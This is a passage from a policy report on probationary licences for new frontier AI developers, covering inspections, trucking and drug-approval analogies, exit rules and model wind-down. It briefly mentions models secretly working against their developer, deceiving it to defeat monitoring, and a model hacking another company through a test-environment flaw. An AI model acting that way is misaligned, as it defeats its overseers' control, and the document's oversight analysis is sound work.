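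## Inspecting more closely in the early years

Under a probationary licence, the regulator would inspect a newcomer more often than an established developer, as bank regulators do with new banks. The regulator has to decide how often inspectors visit, whether they give notice, whether any of them are stationed at the developer permanently, and what the developer must let them see.

### Residents, visitors and surprise visits

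Quarterly visits alone would be too infrequent for a developer like Applicant A, whose 87-day training run could be nearly finished before the inspectors came back. The regulator could time visits to the developer's hold points or keep someone on site.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. A resident inspector learns what normal work looks like, which makes unusual events easier to notice. Visiting specialists know more about particular subjects, such as the security of model weights, and have had less time to become friends with the staff they inspect. A new AI developer needs both kinds of inspector, at least during its first large training run.

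Unannounced visits matter because a developer that knows the date can correct or hide faults beforehand. Suppose staff at a careless developer switch off some monitoring on one working day in ten. Four one-day surprise visits would have a 34 per cent chance of including such a day, and twelve would have a 72 per cent chance. Inspectors could find the same habit in the logs on any visit, as long as staff can't edit those logs. Surprise visits are therefore most useful for finding faults that leave no record, such as a shared password.

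| Evidence | What the inspector does with it | What could mislead the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Records of stopped work | Checks in the logs when the work stopped and who restarted it | Staff pause only work that nobody needs |
| Overruled warnings | Reads the warning, the manager's reply and what happened next | Staff raise worries by phone, so nobody writes them down |
| Incident reports | Searches the logs for incidents that nobody reported | The developer defines "incident" narrowly |
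| Access to weights | Compares who can copy the weights with who needs to | Managers remove extra accounts before an announced visit |
| Interviews with junior staff | Asks several people separately about the same event | Managers coach staff or frighten them |

### How America monitors new trucking companies

The United States already gives new trucking and bus companies extra scrutiny. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) has run this programme since January 2003 and describes it in *The New Entrant Safety Review Report to Congress* (2017). A new company that carries goods or passengers between states can start work as soon as it registers, but FMCSA monitors it for 18 months. An auditor originally had to examine the company's safety management within that time. In 2012 Congress shortened the deadline to 12 months for freight companies and 120 days for motorcoach companies.

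The auditor generally waits until the company has operated for at least three months, so that there are enough records to examine, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. State employees carry out most of the audits. The audits are cheap, at roughly $1,100 each, based on federal grants of $32 million in 2016 and about 29,000 audits the year before.

eCFR's *Safety audit* lists 16 violations that fail a company automatically. For 14 of them, one occurrence is enough. They include using a driver who the company knows has tested positive for drugs, and operating without the required insurance. The other two, missing records of drivers' hours and vehicles without periodic inspections, fail the company only if the auditor finds them in at least 51 per cent of the records examined. A company that fails has 60 days to correct the problems, or 45 if it carries passengers or hazardous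 materials, before it loses its registration.

An AI regulator could write a similar list. For example, a developer might fail at once for deleting logs, hiding a serious incident or training past a hold point, but fail for late incident reports only if most were late. Such a list is easy to apply equally to every developer. But it covers only the faults its drafters foresaw, so inspectors would also need the power to fail a developer for other serious faults, and would have to give their reasons in writing.

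### Whether the audits reduced crashes

FMCSA has not shown that the audits reduce crashes. In 2015 new companies had 3.31 crashes per 100 vehicles, 57 per cent more than the 2.10 at established ones. New companies' roadside inspection results did improve during the programme. In the 2014 financial year, inspectors found a fault serious enough to take a driver or vehicle off the road in 29.6 per cent of inspections of companies in their first month, but in 22.6 per cent by month 18. FMCSA had no group of unaudited newcomers for comparison, so the effect of the audit can't be separated from that of experience. Some of the worst companies may also have closed before month 18, which would lower the rate among those that remained.

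FMCSA found no improvement in crashes among new companies as a group. It suggested that the many ordinary companies hid what was happening at the dangerous ones. Newcomers that had three or more inspections within 90 days, and whose drivers or vehicles failed at least half of them, had 7.12 crashes per 100 vehicles. But if the audits had greatly reduced crashes at those companies, the average for the whole group should have fallen a little too. FMCSA asked Congress to end the requirement to audit every newcomer so that it could concentrate on companies that showed signs of danger.

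Companies that completed the programme's 18 months of monitoring still crashed more than established companies. *New Entrant Training and Testing* (Stowe, 2024) presents an FMCSA comparison of more than 170,000 companies that graduated between 2015 and 2020 with randomly chosen established companies of similar size. In the two years after graduation, the newer companies had 8.64 crashes per 100 vehicles, against 4.26 for the established ones, and nearly twice as many fatal crashes. The audits may still have prevented some crashes; nobody knows how the graduates would have driven without them.

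Training may have helped more. In Montana in 2005 and 2006, 221 new companies had half a day of individual teaching, and some also went through a mock audit. Over three and a half years they had 0.060 to 0.065 crashes per driver, compared with 0.112 for untrained new companies. A second project, from 2010 to 2012, taught companies in groups and included safety culture. Stowe reports nearly 30 per cent fewer crashes, but the rates given, 0.067 and 0.085 per driver, amount to a 21 per cent reduction. The analysis covered only 170 of the 243 participating companies and left out those that skipped the mock audit, so the companies it counted may have been more careful than the rest.

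Better evidence that inspection can prevent harm comes from California workplaces. The state's safety agency had chosen workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen, and found that inspection reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent. Those inspectors looked for common hazards, such as unguarded machines, that an employer can fix in a week. An AI inspector would more often look for early signs of something that has never happened at that company.

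### Failed companies that return under new names

Some trucking companies, which regulators call chameleon carriers, escape a bad record by closing and registering again. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, searched for applicants whose details matched those of an earlier company with a reason to hide, such as a history of violations (*Motor Carrier Safety*, 2012). It found 1,136 in 2010, up from 759 in 2005. Of these, 18 per cent were involved in severe crashes, compared with 6 per cent of other new applicants. GAO (2009) also found that about 9 per cent of the bus companies that FMCSA ordered off the road over two years had probably returned under another name.

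The new-company audit was poorly designed to catch them. Auditors asked about links with earlier companies but had no guidance on how to interpret the answers. FMCSA issued guidance and trained more than 850 people in 2012, then extended its applicant screening to freight companies in 2016.

A company in trouble can still let its registration number lapse, apply for another and get a fresh 18 months, according to FreightWaves' *Inside hotshot trucking's ghost fleets*. The article describes 32 linked companies that reported a total of 38 vehicles, although inspection records showed 6,082. Federal rules have prohibited this kind of evasion since 2012, but Mondaq's *Chameleon Carriers* describes enforcement up to 2026 as essentially nonexistent. In May 2026 the Department of Transportation launched a registration system that checks applicants' identity documents and faces, according to The Blaze's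 *Fraudulent trucking carriers just ran out of road with new registration system* (2026). A bill described in FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026) would let the transportation secretary deactivate certain numbers immediately.

Evasion is easier when there are too few inspectors. Land Line's *Trucking groups want Congress, FMCSA to crack down on bad actors* (2026) reports a letter in which two trade associations cited FMCSA data showing that audits routinely covered less than a quarter of the companies in the programme, and that only 58.5 per cent of those audits were on time. The associations represent existing truckers, who gain when newcomers face more checks, but the figures suggest that a regulator that promises to inspect everyone may fail to do so.

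A large AI developer could not disappear so easily, because few companies rent 100,000 chips, but Applicant C could move its modified model and a dozen engineers to a new company within days. A licence application should therefore name the people who control the company and the origin of every model it will build on. Inspectors could also compare the models' weights, since a lightly modified copy stays numerically close to the original. The rule should cover only the people who ran the failed company's work, so that junior engineers can take other jobs without the company's record counting against them.

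### Audit duties that grow with a developer's size

American AI proposals mostly require more inspection of bigger companies. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would require them of large developers, which would have to publish a redacted version of each report, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. An IVO would also assess very large developers continuously, with access to their unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. In November, California's governor proposed that the state license such bodies, but this still needs legislation.

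These tiers would give Applicant B a yearly audit and Applicant A none. Under probation, inspectors would instead inspect both the most in their first years, and less as they built up a record on each.

The regulator should also start inspecting before a developer has a product to release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes reviews that covered whole companies and did not depend on a release. Participants gave METR their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. They also had the right to approve which of that information METR published. A licence would have to remove that right for inspectors' reports to the regulator.

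### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of work itself, but the breach did happen before any release.

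Anthropic was the first developer to allow closer inspection. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge, but it cannot veto METR's findings. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

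OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the insides of models. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the access falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs, whereas an employee can follow up a problem that nobody planned to study.

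Interviews depend on staff feeling safe to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. A licence should let inspectors interview anyone in private and make it an offence to punish an employee for answering.

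### How many inspectors six newcomers would need

Suppose six newcomers hold probationary licences. Each has two resident inspectors, and five more inspectors visit it for ten working days every quarter. The residents fill 12 posts. The visits take 6 × 4 × 5 × 10 = 1,200 person-days a year, or about five and a half people working 220 days each, so the regulator needs 17 or 18 full-time staff in total. If each day on site requires another day of preparation and writing, it needs about 23, before counting managers or holiday cover.

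The UK AI Security Institute, one of the largest government bodies of its kind, had a little over 100 technical staff in 2025, and it hired them mainly to test models and do research. Inspecting six newcomers on this plan would take 18 inspectors, about a sixth of that number. Recruitment would be a bigger problem than money. At $500,000 each, the inspectors would cost $9 million a year. The June discussion draft would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay experts above normal government rates, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office.

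Even this may be too few people for each developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. An entrant with 200 staff produces far fewer documents than Anthropic, but Applicant B, with 1,500 staff, might need a larger team than Applicant A.

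C could manage with less inspection. Its share of the plan would cost about $1.5 million, or 2.5 per cent of its spending, compared with about 0.1 per cent for A. FMCSA faced a similar problem and let lower-risk trucking companies submit documents for a remote audit. In its trial, about 60 per cent of new companies qualified, and the remote audits took a third less time. The regulator could read C's agent logs remotely and visit only occasionally, unless it found something wrong.

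### Friendly inspectors, paid auditors and paperwork

Inspectors who share an office with a developer's staff for years may start to see problems as the staff do. Some will also hope for a job there, since AI companies pay far more than governments. The regulator could replace one of the two resident inspectors every nine months, so that one always knows the site and neither stays longer than 18 months. It could also require inspectors to wait a year before joining a company they had inspected, though this would make the posts harder to fill.

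Private auditors have a more direct conflict of interest when the developer chooses and pays them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay one evaluator, Accenture, for its work and that the two companies also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Accenture may still do honest work, but it has more to lose from a harsh report than METR.

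Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. To test a remedy, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for about half of 473 plants in an experiment published in 2013. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some readings. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less. An AI regulator could copy this almost exactly by charging developers a levy and assigning the auditors itself, although there are so few qualified auditors that it could hardly assign them at random.

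Inspecting more often does not always improve compliance much. In a second experiment, run in Gujarat at the same time as the first, Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate of inspection at some plants, and compliance rose only slightly. They concluded that the extra visits rarely reached the worst polluters because the regulator had to assign them at random. This supports FMCSA's wish to concentrate inspections on companies that show signs of danger. An AI regulator would have no such signs at first, so it would have to start by inspecting every newcomer, then move its visiting inspectors towards the developers where resident inspectors had found the most trouble.

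Companies may also respond to inspection by learning to produce good paperwork. The share of new trucking companies that passed their audit rose from 68 per cent in 2011 to 82 per cent in 2015, but the group's crash record did not improve. Companies may have learned which documents auditors wanted. Managers at an AI developer would find it harder to prepare for an inspector who picks near misses from the logs and traces them.

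## Ending probation: full licence, extension or refusal

Inspections add to the regulator's file on each newcomer, and eventually the regulator has to grant a full licence, extend the probation or refuse. The probationary licence should state from the start how the regulator will choose. By the time probation ends, Applicant A will have spent about $420 million on chips for its first frontier run alone, and it will fight any new rule that could waste that money.

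### A date, a list of evidence, or both

A fixed end date for probation is the easiest rule to apply. Investors can plan around it, and officials can't prolong probation out of caution. But a developer could reach that date without having done any frontier work.

Requiring a list of evidence keeps the developer on probation until it has done the work. The regulator might ask for two training runs under inspection and a limited release. A developer in a hurry could complete the list within a few months, before a commercial crisis or the loss of senior staff had tested its habits. Without a final date, an anxious regulator could also keep finding the evidence inadequate, and the developer might never leave probation.

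Combining the two deals with most of these problems. For example, a licence could require at least 24 months of inspected frontier work and a list of evidence, and the regulator would have to decide by month 36. The regulator could extend probation once, for 12 months, if it named the missing evidence and the developer could realistically produce it in that time. Without this limit, the regulator would never have to refuse anyone, and a weak developer could stay in business for years on a licence meant to be temporary.

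The regulator can decide on each permission separately. After two years, developer A might have shown that it trains models safely, but without customers it can't show that it detects customer misuse. The regulator could give it full permission to train but keep its reach cap until it has completed a limited release. The restricted banks in Australia that later closed had received full licences before they had tried lending.

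### If the regulator misses the deadline

The law also has to specify what happens if month 36 arrives without a decision.

| Default | Who gains from delay | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| The licence lapses | Established rivals, and officials who would rather not sign a refusal | The developer and its customers |
| The licence continues on the same terms | A developer content with restricted work | A developer that needs to grow, and the public if the restricted work is itself dangerous |
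| The licence becomes full | A developer with weak evidence | The public |

If probationary licences lapse by default, the regulator can refuse a full licence by doing nothing, without giving reasons a court could examine. If they become full licences by default, a developer with weak evidence can answer questions slowly and send thousands of pages in the last month of probation. The regulator would then have to choose between a rushed refusal and a rushed approval. There is some evidence that rushing causes harm. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs American regulators approved in the two months before a review deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though the regulators disputed the data.

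Under American administrative law, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides. The Indian Point 2 reactor near New York City ran for almost five years after its licence was originally due to expire in September 2013 because its owner had applied early enough. A delay that long would weaken an AI licence without anyone deciding to, because better training methods would let the developer build more capable models under the same compute cap.

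A fairer default would depend on who caused the delay. If the developer had filed complete evidence on time, its licence would continue on the same terms and it could ask a court to order a decision. If it had filed late or left out evidence, the licence would lapse. The regulator would have 30 days after filing to list anything missing, so it couldn't declare the application incomplete at the last minute.

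### What a regulator can infer from a clean record

On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, partly to praise its crew for seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. That evening a blowout caused an explosion that killed 11 people. The crew's record covered a different kind of accident, but even seven years without a blowout would have been weak evidence that one was unlikely.

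Suppose serious incidents happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The chance of having none in *T* years is e<sup>−rT</sup>. This falls to 5 per cent when *rT* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. If a developer has had no serious incidents in *T* years, the regulator can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*T* a year.

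| Years without a serious incident | Highest yearly rate the regulator can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 300 | 0.01 |

These figures are upper limits, and most developers with clean records probably have much lower rates. But to rule out a rate of one disaster a century, the regulator would have to watch a developer for 300 years. Combining the clean records of six newcomers over three years gives 18 years of data and lowers the limit to one incident every six years. That helps only if the six are equally safe, and the regulator is still trying to find out whether they are. Assuming a constant rate also favours the developer, because the models it trains in its fourth year will be more capable than those in its record.

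A clean record helps a regulator tell careful developers from careless ones when accidents are common, but much less when they are rare. Suppose a careless developer has one serious incident every three or four years (0.3 a year) and a careful one has a tenth as many. Three clean years would raise a regulator's confidence that the developer is careful from 70 per cent to 84 per cent. If the careless developer instead has one incident a century and the careful one has one every thousand years, the same record would raise that confidence only to about 70.6 per cent.

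### Evidence that builds up faster

Regulators in other industries use leading indicators, which are signs of how well an organisation controls danger before anyone gets hurt. Unlike disasters, near misses and drills happen often enough to count. A graduation list for Applicant B might include these, with illustrative thresholds:

- B's staff promptly reported at least 90 per cent of the near misses that inspectors later found in the logs.
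- The deputy on duty stopped the work in time in all of 60 unannounced drills.
- Work stopped every time the chief safety officer asked, including at least once when stopping delayed a launch.
- B's staff had already found at least 80 per cent of the faults that inspectors found independently.

The condition on near misses uses a percentage because the raw number of reports is ambiguous. Reports may double because more is going wrong or because staff have started to trust the reporting system. A developer that wanted a high number could also report trivial events.

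The calculation for years also applies to drills. If the deputies pass *n* drills without a failure, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that they would fail fewer than about 3 in *n*. Passing sixty drills in a row puts the limit at 5 per cent, which takes about 14 months at one drill a week. The result applies only to emergencies that resemble the drills, so inspectors should vary the time, the fault and the person on duty.

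The last condition uses ecologists' method for estimating the number of fish in a lake. Suppose B's staff have listed 40 faults in its monitoring. Inspectors who haven't seen the list find 20, of which 16 are on it. B's staff had therefore found 80 per cent of the faults the inspectors found. If those 20 are a fair sample of all the faults, B's 40 are about 80 per cent of the total, so there are about 50, including six that nobody has yet found. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to notice the same obvious faults and miss the same obscure ones.

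The FRONTIER Act would supply some of the information for such a record. The online post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* says that three of the bill's four types of critical safety incident require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring. The post adds that the bill would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in the earlier draft to 72 hours. But deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many useful near misses would not meet these conditions, so a licence would need a broader definition.

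Nobody knows whether any of these indicators predicts AI catastrophes, because there have been none to compare them with. A developer that reports faults, responds to alarms and finds its own mistakes is likely to be safer than one that doesn't, but it could still miss a danger that neither its staff nor the inspectors had imagined.

### Provisional drug approvals that lasted too long

For more than 30 years, American drug regulators have struggled with provisional approvals that stayed in place without enough evidence to support them. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval for drugs against serious diseases. It lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then usually run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live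 longer or better.

Many of those trials ran late. In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 of the 278 applications the FDA had approved this way still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of these, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials from 2018 to 2021.

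Removing a drug could also take years. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The maker contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

Accelerated approval benefited some patients by getting them good drugs early. In 2018 FDA staff reviewed 93 uses of cancer drugs approved this way and reported that companies had met the requirement to confirm a benefit in 51. Bishal Gyawali, Spencer Hey and Aaron Kesselheim re-examined the same 93 in 2019 and found that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival in only 19. In another 19, the trials had shown improvement only in the same surrogate measure used for the original approval. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by granting a full licence because a developer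 had repeated the tests it had passed to get a provisional one.

A later study by Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) looked at 46 uses of cancer drugs more than five years after accelerated approval. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, although confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life in only 20. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

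Drug companies had little reason to finish trials quickly, because they could sell a drug at full price while its trial was unfinished. Probationary caps would give most AI developers a stronger motive to finish probation, but a compute cap would barely affect Applicant C, which might be content to remain on probation. Its probationary licence should therefore have a firm end date.

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. Companies must now report progress about every six months, and the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. An AI licence could copy these rules. For example, the regulator would not raise B's caps until B was running the drills and fault searches that would count towards its full licence. It is too early to tell whether the reform will stop provisional approvals from lasting too long.

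### Refusing a developer that already has a model

A refused developer can't undo its training run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The company's staff may have copied it many times. The developer should therefore agree to a wind-down plan before it trains the model, while it still wants the licence. A plan for B might look like this:

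| Subject | What happens after refusal |
|---|---|
| Weights | An independent custodian keeps one encrypted copy, and the regulator and the custodian each hold part of the key. B deletes the rest, and inspectors check its storage and access logs |
| Sale | B may sell the model only to a developer with a licence to run it |
| Customers | New sales stop at once. Existing customers get 60 days to move, unless the model is too dangerous to leave running |
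| Staff | Safety and security staff stay until the custodian has the weights. Everyone else may leave |
| Compute | B disconnects its agents and loses access to the chips for frontier work, but keeps the logs |
| Cost | B pays from a fund that creditors can't touch |

Deletion is the weakest part of the plan, because an inspector can confirm that B has deleted the copies on its systems but can't rule out that an employee took one home. The regulator should therefore restrict and record copying from the first day of the licence. Keeping one copy risks theft, but it lets investigators study the model if another copy turns up or if B wins an appeal.

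The fund need not be large. If B's 65 safety staff cost $500,000 each a year, keeping them for six months would cost about $16 million. Keeping C's three for the same period would cost $750,000, or 1.25 per cent of its yearly spending. These sums exclude the custodian's fees and any refunds B might owe its customers. The money has to be in the fund before training begins, because a refused developer may be close to bankruptcy. The Shoreham nuclear plant's reactor cost about $186 million to dismantle after only low-power tests.

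Bankruptcy law gives the public some protection. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), which concerned a site contaminated with toxic waste oil, the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon property in breach of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. A court might apply this to model weights, but nobody has tested it. The ruling also covers only abandonment, so a licensing law should explicitly ban selling the weights to a reckless buyer.

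In C's case, the original open-weight model would remain public whatever the regulator did, so C's plan would mainly have to shut down agents running on customers' computers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to suspend or shut them down, which could include cutting off users. A shutdown switch would stop the agents, but someone could still restart C's modified weights on other machines.

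### Suspending a model or declining to widen a licence

The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop developers, but this power works differently from a licence. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's use, if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or means of access, and it would also bind companies that took over the developer's business.

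The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to replace the provisional order before it expired.

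A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the developer met its stated conditions, and answer any request to lift it within 14 days. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison.

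At the hearing, the government would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. Except for constitutional claims, a developer could not go to court until the order became final, which might take 45 days. That would be a long wait for a company with one product, but the procedure would be far clearer than the one Anthropic faced in June 2026.

| | Emergency order | Declining to widen a licence |
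|---|---|---|
| Who has to produce evidence | The government, of danger | The developer, of safety |
| What the developer loses | Work or sales it already had | Permission it never had |
| How long it lasts | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Until the developer produces the evidence or its licence ends |
| If the evidence is unclear | The model stays in use | The caps stay in place |

Suppose B asks to connect its agents to the wider internet, and inspectors find that B's staff have been missing half the faults in their monitoring. An emergency order would probably fail, because this finding doesn't show that a catastrophe is near. Under a probationary licence, the regulator could refuse the request and leave B's existing work alone. It could do this without predicting a disaster, though it would need to explain which evidence was missing.

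Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but asked Congress for more ways to make companies close safety gaps before a catastrophe was imminent. The objection is sound if courts read "imminent" in its ordinary sense, but the bill's definition is looser. It covers any "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. A Secretary could therefore argue that such a risk was present even if no disaster was close. That reading would give officials much of the power of a licensing regulator, without the evidence list or fixed decision dates that would protect a licence holder.

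The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes emergency orders as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A federal regulator that declined to widen a licence for lack of evidence would be acting on different grounds, though a developer might well dispute this in court. The clause does not bind states, and Trahan's rewrite would preserve stricter state laws. If Congress passed it, a state could keep a new developer's caps in place even when the Secretary of Commerce had no grounds to suspend the developer's model.

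## Blocking good entrants and passing bad ones

A decision under a probationary licence can wrongly block a developer that would have been safe or wrongly pass one that is unsafe. Extra checks reduce wrongful passes but increase wrongful blocks.

### The price of a second check

Suppose 20 companies apply for a licence and four of them are careless. The regulator's only check catches 75 per cent of careless companies and wrongly stops 20 per cent of careful ones. On average, it passes one careless company and stops 3.2 of the 16 careful ones, so slightly more than half of the companies it stops are careful.

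The regulator then adds a second check with the same error rates, and a company must pass both. If the errors are independent, a careless company passes both checks with probability 0.25<sup>2</sup>, so the expected number of careless companies that pass is 0.25 out of four. A careful company passes both with probability 0.8<sup>2</sup>, or 64 per cent, so on average nearly six of the 16 fail at least one check. The second check therefore prevents 0.75 wrongful passes and causes about 2.6 more wrongful blocks. It is worth adding only if a wrongful pass does at least 3.4 times as much harm as a wrongful block. That is probably true for a model that could help with a catastrophic attack, but much less clear for a weaker one.

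The checks' errors may not be independent. Suppose 15 per cent of careless companies have a fault that no check covers, such as managers who quietly punish staff for raising problems. Each check still misses 25 per cent of careless companies, but the checks now miss some of the same ones.

| Checks | Careless companies that pass all of them, out of 4 | Careful companies that fail at least one, out of 16 |
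|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3.2 |
| Two, independent | 0.25 | 5.8 |
| Two, with a shared blind spot | 0.65 | 5.8 |
| Three, with a shared blind spot | 0.61 | 7.8 |

With the blind spot, a third check stops two additional careful companies and catches almost no careless ones. Wrongful passes stay above 0.6 however many checks of this kind the regulator adds. A different kind of check would help more. For example, after two document reviews, the regulator could search the logs for unreported near misses.

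In 2026, three large developers, Anthropic, Google and Meta, used the same outside company, Irregular, to test their models' hacking ability, and an error in the test environment left models connected to the internet. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, quote Irregular's description of Meta's case as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A regulator that treated the three companies' tests as independent evidence of good containment would have been misled.

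A company that fails a check can often try again. Suppose a licence has four holds with the original error rates. If any failure were final, a careful developer would have only a 41 per cent chance of getting through. Allowing a second attempt at each hold would raise that to 85 per cent. A careless developer's chance would rise from 0.4 per cent to about 4 per cent if errors were independent. With the blind spot, it would be about 15 per cent whether or not second attempts were allowed. Second attempts therefore prevent most wrongful refusals with little loss of safety, as long as careful companies fail mainly through bad luck. If a check misjudges an unusual but safe way of working, the company will fail again.

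### How staged licences could keep newcomers out

Even a developer that eventually passes loses time. Four three-month holds add up to a year. If the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about eightfold over that year.

| Length of each hold | Total delay from four holds | Growth in frontier task length |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 12 months | 8 times |
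| One month | 4 months | 2 times |
| Two weeks | Just under 2 months | 1.4 times |

These figures overstate the loss, because a newcomer can continue its research during a hold and use methods that others publish. But it may have to pay for idle chips. Renting 100,000 H100 chips for three months would cost Applicant A about $440 million, slightly more than the cost of its whole training run. Four such holds would cost $1.75 billion, more than A spends on research in a year. A could avoid the cost of the first hold by renting the chips only after the regulator lifts the hold, but a hold in the middle of the run would be expensive.

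*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an American approval agency that would let developers continue training during most of the checking. Before training starts, the developer forecasts what its model will be able to do at each checkpoint. The developer then tests each checkpoint, and the agency can order a pause if the model is far ahead of the forecast, for example if it matches the best existing models a third of the way through training. Meanwhile, the developer and the agency agree on what evidence the model will need before release. This would save months. But a newcomer has no earlier frontier models on which to base its forecasts, so it would probably get them wrong more often than an established developer and face more pauses.

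Compliance also has fixed costs. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article, argues that large companies can easily absorb audit costs but start-ups cannot. Under the staffing formula and inspection plan described earlier, Applicant A would pay about $7 million a year, or 0.6 per cent of its spending, and Applicant C about $3 million, or 5 per cent. The objection is therefore much stronger for small developers than for rich newcomers.

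*Certified Safe* calls the burden on entrants a "shallow challenge" that subsidies and extra help from the agency could solve. That is too optimistic, because a subsidy can pay for an auditor but can't make up for lost time. The paper also notes that companies with many past approvals tend to get new ones faster and with less evidence, so newcomers would wait longest even though they are least able to withstand a delay.

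Investors may be unwilling to fund a developer whose permission is uncertain. If A had a 41 per cent chance of getting through its holds, success would have to be worth about 2.4 times as much as it would with certain permission to justify the same investment. With an 85 per cent chance, the multiple would be only about 1.2. An unpredictable wait is harder to price. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, Amuse on X asks whether a new lab could meet its obligations before its money ran out, and worries most about a shortage of approved assessors.

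Such a shortage could arise quickly. Suppose three assessors can each handle two reviews at a time, and each review takes three months. Together they can complete 24 a year, enough for six newcomers with four holds each but leaving no time for established developers. If one assessor closed, eight reviews would wait until the following year. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit office to study the assessor market annually, including its capacity and barriers to entry, which would at least reveal a queue.

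The fall in new bank charters after 2008 is only weak evidence that probation stops entry, since low interest rates seem to explain most of it.

### Who says that licences protect incumbents

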